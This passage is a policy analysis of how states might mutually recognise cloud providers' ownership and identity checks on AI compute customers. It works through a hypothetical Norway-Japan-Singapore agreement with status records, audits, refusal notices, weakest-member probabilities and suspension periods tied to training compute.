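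A right to withdraw is useful only if the host state can tell that something is wrong. Nicolaidis also thinks the host needs fair arbitration and the practical ability to exclude what it has admitted. The host may learn of a problem late, as happened with the airline that US customs took two years to suspend and with Danske Bank's Estonian branch.

### Endings that have little to do with the checks

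Recognition can end for reasons unrelated to the quality of the checks. Swiss medical devices lost access to the EU because of a dispute over a wider treaty, and Swiss stock exchanges apparently did too. The United States withdrew the approved status of foreign-owned chip factories in China without accusing any of them of breaking a condition. In each case the side that ended recognition had the stronger bargaining position.

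Politics does not always decide the outcome. Argentina and New Zealand lost their places on the EU's list after poor evaluations, and Russia lost its place in 2012 over weak safeguards.

Some agreements protect individual firms better than they protect the arrangement as a whole. Under the EU-US agreement on product testing, a regulator needs objective reasons to challenge a single laboratory, but either side can end the entire agreement just by giving notice.

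### What changes without a common court

The strongest forms of recognition have developed within shared institutions. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany had to admit a French blackcurrant liqueur made to French rules, because a clear label would have protected German consumers well enough. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two arrangements in which countries accept each other's rules for goods in this general way: the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both rest on unusually close economic integration and common political institutions.

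The EU's electronic identity system belongs to this group, as did the old rule that banks could rely on checks by banks in other member states. Spain does not need an express power to suspend Estonian identities, partly because EU law binds Estonia and the Commission and the Court can enforce it. Japan would have no such assurance about Norway. It also could not safely copy a document-based peer review and then accept every result.

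Switzerland is in between. Its product rules are aligned with the EU's, but the two have no shared way to interpret them, and recognition for medical devices ended after EU law changed. Independent states that recognise each other's rules would have to keep renewing their agreement to avoid losing recognition in the same way.

Countries have less to do if they only recognise each other's checkers. Nicolaidis and Shaffer report that in 2004 the Commission concluded that agreements to accept each other's tests without aligning standards had proved unattainable. The telecommunications annex and the later drug agreement suggest that it gave up too early.

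The lessons about failure transfer best to independent states, which would face the same problems with fewer ways to solve them. Common EU law did not prevent the confusion between Danish and Estonian bank supervisors or ensure that Spain and Bulgaria properly recognised other members' trusted traders. Some features of the identity system should also transfer, such as assurance levels that specify the evidence behind an identity, because they need agreed definitions but no court.

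### How cloud customers differ

A provider can cut off a cloud customer within minutes. This makes recognition easier, because a host state needs less proof beforehand if it can quickly reverse a mistake. By contrast, Nicolaidis and Shaffer write that a government that has allowed foreign satellite television channels may find it almost impossible to block them later. The advantage is smaller for short cloud rentals, since a customer may have finished training a model and downloaded it before anyone discovers the mistake.

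A few large customers account for most of the risk, which makes recognition harder. Large customers need recognition less than small ones do and, unlike trusted traders, who make many shipments, they give the host state little chance to learn from experience. In *Balancing benefits and costs*, Nicolaidis warns that reputation is a poor safeguard against a small chance of a very large loss, such as an insurer's bankruptcy. A good record with a handful of AI developers would similarly be weak evidence about the next one.

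Resale also makes recognition harder, because even a sound check of a reseller doesn't identify the people who use its chips. According to the National Law Review, the US chip rule of November 2026 counts computing power that reaches a restricted company through an intermediary, so a supplier also has to ask about the reseller's customers. Each further reseller or customer may be in another country, outside any agreement between the first two countries. Customs comes closest to a solution, because a trader can often rely on a business partner's recognised status.

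National security causes the most difficulty. Officials may be unable to share the intelligence behind a refusal, and the regulator that understands the checks may not make the decision. A regulator that is directed by other parts of government and likely to face intense legislative oversight also has little to gain from trusting a foreign inspector. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November 2026 rule, according to a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes predictions of intense congressional oversight at the time.

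Harm from AI could also cross borders whether or not countries recognise each other's checks. An unsafe phone endangers people mainly in the country that imports it, and that country can protect them by refusing it. A dangerous AI model trained in Norway could harm people in Japan even if Japan had rejected every Norwegian check, so Japan would have a reason to care about Norway's standard either way. Nicolaidis argues that harm to outsiders usually justifies harmonising rules first, at close to the strictest country's level.

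But a security purpose doesn't rule out recognition. The United States created its trusted-trader programme to counter terrorism, and it recognises other countries' programmes while keeping the right to search any container.

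## How an agreement on cloud customer checks could work

This section describes a hypothetical treaty between Norway, Japan and Singapore that combines parts of the banking, product-testing, identity and customs arrangements. Its terms and figures are invented unless a source is named. It is meant to let the Singaporean AI developer, once it has passed a check in Norway, rent 4,000 chips in Japan without proving again who it is and who owns it.

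### What recent proposals leave open

Researchers have published several plans for international oversight of computing power, mostly as part of treaties to limit or pause AI development. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include on-site inspectors and five include reports on computing use, but only two include customer checks by compute providers. None of the policy categories in the comparison covers one state accepting another's customer checks.

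*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out one of those two plans. Governments or an international body would require checks on customers above a computing threshold, and regulators would inspect providers' customer records, usage logs and system settings. The plan leaves open whether a Japanese provider could rely on a customer check done in Norway. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a multilateral body that would set safety standards, certify compliance through features built into chips, and audit contested cases. The chip features would show what the chips are doing without identifying the customers who rent them.

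The closest earlier idea to recognition came from Heim and colleagues, who suggested in 2024 that the United States could let compute providers report on a customer from an allied country to that country's government, if the two governments exchanged some information. Applied to the example, this would mean that the Norwegian provider reports on the developer to Singapore, which is one reason to include Singapore in the agreement. Another is that Singapore's authorities run the company register and can question the people behind a local company more easily than Norway or Japan can.

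### A file of facts and a short signed record

The three states first agree on a minimum customer file. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists what chip exporters should collect about high-risk buyers, and most of it would suit cloud customers too. The list includes the company's registration number and address, its parent companies and subsidiaries, its directors and top executives, and its owners and their percentage shares.

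The file should contain facts and leave the legal conclusions to each state. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (Kurz, 2026) proposes this separation for identity checks in general. The design is untested and was published in the journal of Kurz's own institute, but it solves a practical problem here. Japan could not apply a 10 percent threshold using a Norwegian file that stated only that the developer had no beneficial owners under Norwegian law. If the file instead stated that a named investor held 20 percent through a named holding company, both states could apply their own definitions.

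The same method works for lists of risky countries. The Norwegian provider records where each owner and director is based, and Japan checks those locations against its own list. The three states would still need to agree on the minimum shareholding at which an owner must be listed in the file, say 10 percent. Setting a minimum would not fully satisfy the US chip rule, which has none.

The full file stays in Norway. The Norwegian provider gives the developer a *status record*, a short electronic document that the provider signs digitally so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. It contains:

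- the developer's legal name and Singaporean registration number
- the facts that the provider verified, the date, and the strength of the evidence, using agreed levels like those for EU electronic identities
- the version of the minimum file that applied
- the names of the provider and its supervisor
- whether the developer resells computing power
- the renewal date

The names of owners and directors go in a separate signed part, which the developer releases only to providers it wants to rent from. Kurz criticises systems that store only "verified" or "not verified", because nobody can later find out what the check covered.

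The record expires after 12 months, or as soon as control of the developer changes. The developer must report any new owner whose stake is above the minimum within 14 days. If its Norwegian contract ends, it can ask the Japanese provider to take over the file and renew the record. Otherwise the record lapses on its renewal date, so an outdated file can't stay in use for years.

### What the Japanese provider does with the record

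When the developer applies in Japan, the Japanese provider takes these steps:

1. It confirms the signature and asks an online service whether the record is still valid.
2. It gets a new extract from the Singaporean company register.
3. It confirms that the person placing the order acts for the developer.
4. It compares the names of the owners and directors with Japan's sanctions lists as they stand that day.
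5. It asks about the purpose of the rental, any resale, and any clients for whom the developer will train models.
6. It decides whether to accept the customer.

The record replaces only the work of tracing and verifying the owners. Japan keeps control over sanctions and licences.

The agreement also would not cover US licences. If the developer wanted to install its own chips in Singapore, its supplier would still need a US licence, whatever the status record showed.

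### Supervisors and test applications

Each state appoints a supervisor, which publishes a list of the compute providers that may issue records. The supervisor has to find those providers itself, since other states could easily miss one. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

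A provider that owns part of an AI developer has a reason to be lenient with it. Heim and colleagues warn that such companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Under the agreement, a record from a provider with a financial stake in the customer would therefore count only after an independent firm repeated the check.

Joint teams from all three supervisors audit each country. They choose customer files at random and trace the owners again. A company can deceive inspectors who see only what it has prepared for them. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers, while one of them posed as an assistant from a law firm.

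Test applications are harder to arrange. With help from the registers, the auditors set up companies with hidden owners and apply to rent chips without telling the provider it is a test. Suppose they send 20 applications to providers in each country, and a country passes if its providers catch at least 16. A country whose providers catch 90 percent of disguised customers would pass about 96 percent of the time. At a catch rate of 50 percent, it would pass less than 1 percent of the time, and at 80 percent, it would pass 63 percent of the time. Twenty applications can therefore identify a bad system but can't reliably distinguish a fairly good one from a very good one.

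New supervisors would have few old files to audit, so the agreement could begin with a two-year trial in which Japanese providers receive Norwegian records but still do their own full checks. If a Norwegian record and a Japanese check disagreed, one side would have made a mistake, and the supervisors could find out which.

### Who is liable for an error

The Japanese provider faces no penalty for an error in the record if it took the six steps and did not ignore a warning sign. Most banks that rely on another bank's check do not have this protection. The Norwegian provider answers to its own supervisor and pays limited compensation, perhaps up to the cost of a new check and any lost rent.

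Who is at fault often depends on dates. Kurz would record both when a fact became true and when the provider learned of it. Suppose a Chinese fund buys 30 percent of the developer on 1 March, and the Japanese provider accepts the old record on 18 March. If the developer had not reported the sale by then, it missed the 14-day deadline and is at fault. If it reported the sale on 5 March and the Norwegian provider did nothing until 25 March, the Norwegian provider is at fault. In both cases, the Japanese provider could not have known about the sale from the record.

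Norway does not pay for harm caused by a model that the developer trained in Japan, but it must correct the record and warn the other members. If Norway leaves a careless provider on its list, Japan can stop accepting that provider's records.

### Resellers

If the developer rented chips through a reseller, a record of the reseller's owners would contain no information about the developer. The agreement therefore requires a separate status record for each reseller customer that uses more than, say, 100 chips, counting companies with the same owner together. A reseller in a member state can issue these records under its supervisor's oversight. If the reseller is based elsewhere, the provider that owns the chips must check these customers itself.

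The provider can check the reseller's answers because it knows how many chips the reseller is using. If the reseller rents 1,000 chips and accounts for only 600, the provider asks about the other 400. Chip exporters have a harder task. Avellar and Grunewald think it would not be feasible to trace every sale through the many small firms that resell chips. Rented chips, by contrast, stay in the data centre, so the provider can switch off access to the ones the reseller can't explain.

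### The weakest member

Suppose three member states, A, B and C, catch a disguised customer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Suppose also that the checks are independent, so the result in one state does not help predict the result in another. The customer wants to use chips in State A, which has the best checks.

If A relies only on its own check, the customer gets in 10 percent of the time. If A accepts records from all three states, the customer can apply in C and get in 50 percent of the time. If it can also try the other states after a refusal, it fails only when all three catch it:

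1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.64

Its chance has risen from 10 to 64 percent, although no state's checks have become worse.

State A can reduce this figure if members share refusals. It could refuse anyone whom another member had refused, which would bring the customer's chance down to 50 percent, but an honest company that C had wrongly refused would then be shut out everywhere. A fairer rule is that A does its own full check after a refusal elsewhere. The customer's best plan is then to try C first and A second:

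0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55

| State A's rule | Disguised customer's best chance |
|---|---|
| Accept only its own check | 10% |
| Accept all three, with refusals secret | 64% |
| Accept all three, but do its own check after any refusal | 55% |
| Refuse anyone whom another member has refused | 50% |
| Accept only A and B, with refusals secret | 28% |

Excluding C helps much more than sharing refusals does, which is why the test applications matter. C could still join the audits and receive warnings, and A could accept C's records once C's results improved. For very large rentals, A could always do its own ownership check and stay at 10 percent.

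The results change if the checks are not independent. At one extreme, any disguise that fools A also fools B, and any that fools B also fools C. The customer's chance is then 50 percent whether or not it can try again, because A and B would also catch any customer that C catches. At the other extreme, no disguise fools more than one state, and the chance is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 80 percent. This could happen if, for example, one state was poor at spotting forged passports and another at tracing holding companies.

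Shared mistakes also make repeated checks less useful. Providers in all three states might search the same commercial database of company owners. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an incomplete database can miss skilled evaders. If the shared database omitted one shareholder, it would mislead all three providers. Kurz would count the three findings as one confirmation. The audits should therefore record which sources each provider used, as well as how often it was right.

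### What a refusal notice contains

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a refused customer can still split its computing between providers or countries. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers could detect this by sharing information through a common platform, much as US financial institutions exchange warnings about fraud.

Under the agreement, supervisors would exchange the notices, so providers would not see lists of their competitors' customers. Each notice would give the date of the refusal, the company's name, address and payment details, and the names of its known owners and directors. It would also give one of three reasons for the refusal: the provider could not confirm the company's identity, the company concealed an owner, or it used false documents. A company that only withdrew its application or forgot a form would not appear in a notice.

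The owners and payment details matter because a disguised customer would probably return under a new company name. Matching them will also produce false alarms, especially for common names, so a match should lead to a full check rather than an automatic refusal. Sharing refusals does nothing against a customer that already knows which state's checks its disguise will pass, because it need not apply anywhere else.

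### Emergency suspension and ordinary withdrawal

The US chip rule's threshold of 12 million TPP gives a convenient measure of what a customer could do while governments decide whether to stop accepting its record. For 16-bit calculations, dividing TPP by 16 gives the number of operations a second in trillions. If the chips run at 40 percent of their maximum speed, the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

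7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds = 2.6 × 10²² operations a day

A customer at the threshold can therefore perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days.

| Time | At 12 million TPP | With 4,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.6 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| 30 days | 7.8 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 90 days | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 120 days | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁵ operations as an example of a first ceiling on training runs. With 4,000 chips, the developer would reach that ceiling in about 73 days. If the developer used 8-bit calculations, it could perform roughly twice as many operations in the same time.

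If Japan suspects that a customer has given a false identity, 90 days is too long to wait. Japan needs an emergency power to suspend a customer's record, or all the records of one provider, within a day. Suspended customers could not add chips, and if Japan had evidence of serious harm, it could order the provider to stop running their work. Norway would have 10 days to reply. Within 30 days, Japan would have to complete its own check or restore the record, so that an unproven suspicion did not become a permanent ban.

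Ordinary withdrawal is for a state that wants to leave the agreement or thinks another member's rules have become too weak. The state has no particular reason to distrust each customer, and customers need time to be checked again. Ninety days, the transition period in the US chip rule, seems reasonable for most customers. Those above 12 million TPP should have only 30 days, which limits the developer in the example to less than half of 10²⁵ operations before its new check.

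*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice for leaving a treaty that limits AI training. The figure is based on the fastest construction of a large data centre so far, to give members enough warning to stay ahead of a country outside the treaty that was building one. Four months is fairly short by international standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. A state leaving an agreement on customer checks only has to arrange new checks, so it can give less notice.

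These periods limit large training runs better than they limit some other dangers. Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing. Even one day could be enough for a customer with such a purpose.

### Secrecy, privacy and the number of customers

Security agencies are unlikely to share their reasons for refusing a company, and may not want to reveal even their interest in it, because a notice could expose a source. The agreement therefore lets Japan accept the developer's identity but refuse the developer for secret reasons, without notifying the other members. Those members would then miss some of the most important warnings unless Japan's intelligence service passed them on privately, so refusal notices would be more useful for detecting fraud than espionage.

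Governments may also not trust each other with customer data. Heim and colleagues mention a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and a 2022 US order that required Microsoft to give access to at least 42,000 accounts. Keeping the full file in Norway reduces this risk, because the Japanese government could obtain only the record and the names that the developer had released.

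Privacy law makes refusals harder to share than records. The European Court of Justice has overturned two successive arrangements for sending personal data from the EU to the United States, as Heim and colleagues note. In 2022 it also struck down general public access to registers of beneficial owners. The EU's data protection law covers people, not companies, so facts about a company can usually cross borders, but the names of its owners need more protection. The developer can ask its owners for permission to release their names to a Japanese provider, but they are unlikely to agree to the release of a notice that accuses them of using false documents.

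The three states would have to authorise refusal notices by law, let people see and correct their entries, and delete entries after a fixed time. A court might still find these safeguards insufficient. If the notices stopped while recognition continued, the disguised customer in the earlier example would again have a 64 percent chance of being accepted. The agreement should therefore let every member return to its own checks as soon as it stops receiving notices.

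The hardest objection to answer may be that the agreement would cover too few customers. Suppose the audits, test applications and online service cost the three states $500,000 a year. If each reused check saves $1,700, as in the banking example, providers would have to reuse 295 checks a year to cover the cost. The few developers that train the largest models would need far fewer checks than that. If Japan kept its own ownership check for very large rentals, the Singaporean developer would save almost nothing.

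At the $39 per check that the US Department of Commerce assumed, providers would have to reuse about 12,800 checks a year. Rules like India's, which cover every customer, would produce that many checks, but reusing them would not save enough money. The best prospects are medium-sized companies that have complicated ownership and rent cloud services in several countries, but nobody appears to have counted them.

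Supporters could reply that test applications and refusal notices are useful even if no provider reuses a check, because they show each state how well its own providers check customers. This is a good argument for cooperation between supervisors, but they can cooperate without mutual recognition. Norway, Japan and Singapore could start with the tests and notices, count the customers that apply in more than one of the three countries, and add the status record if there are enough such customers.
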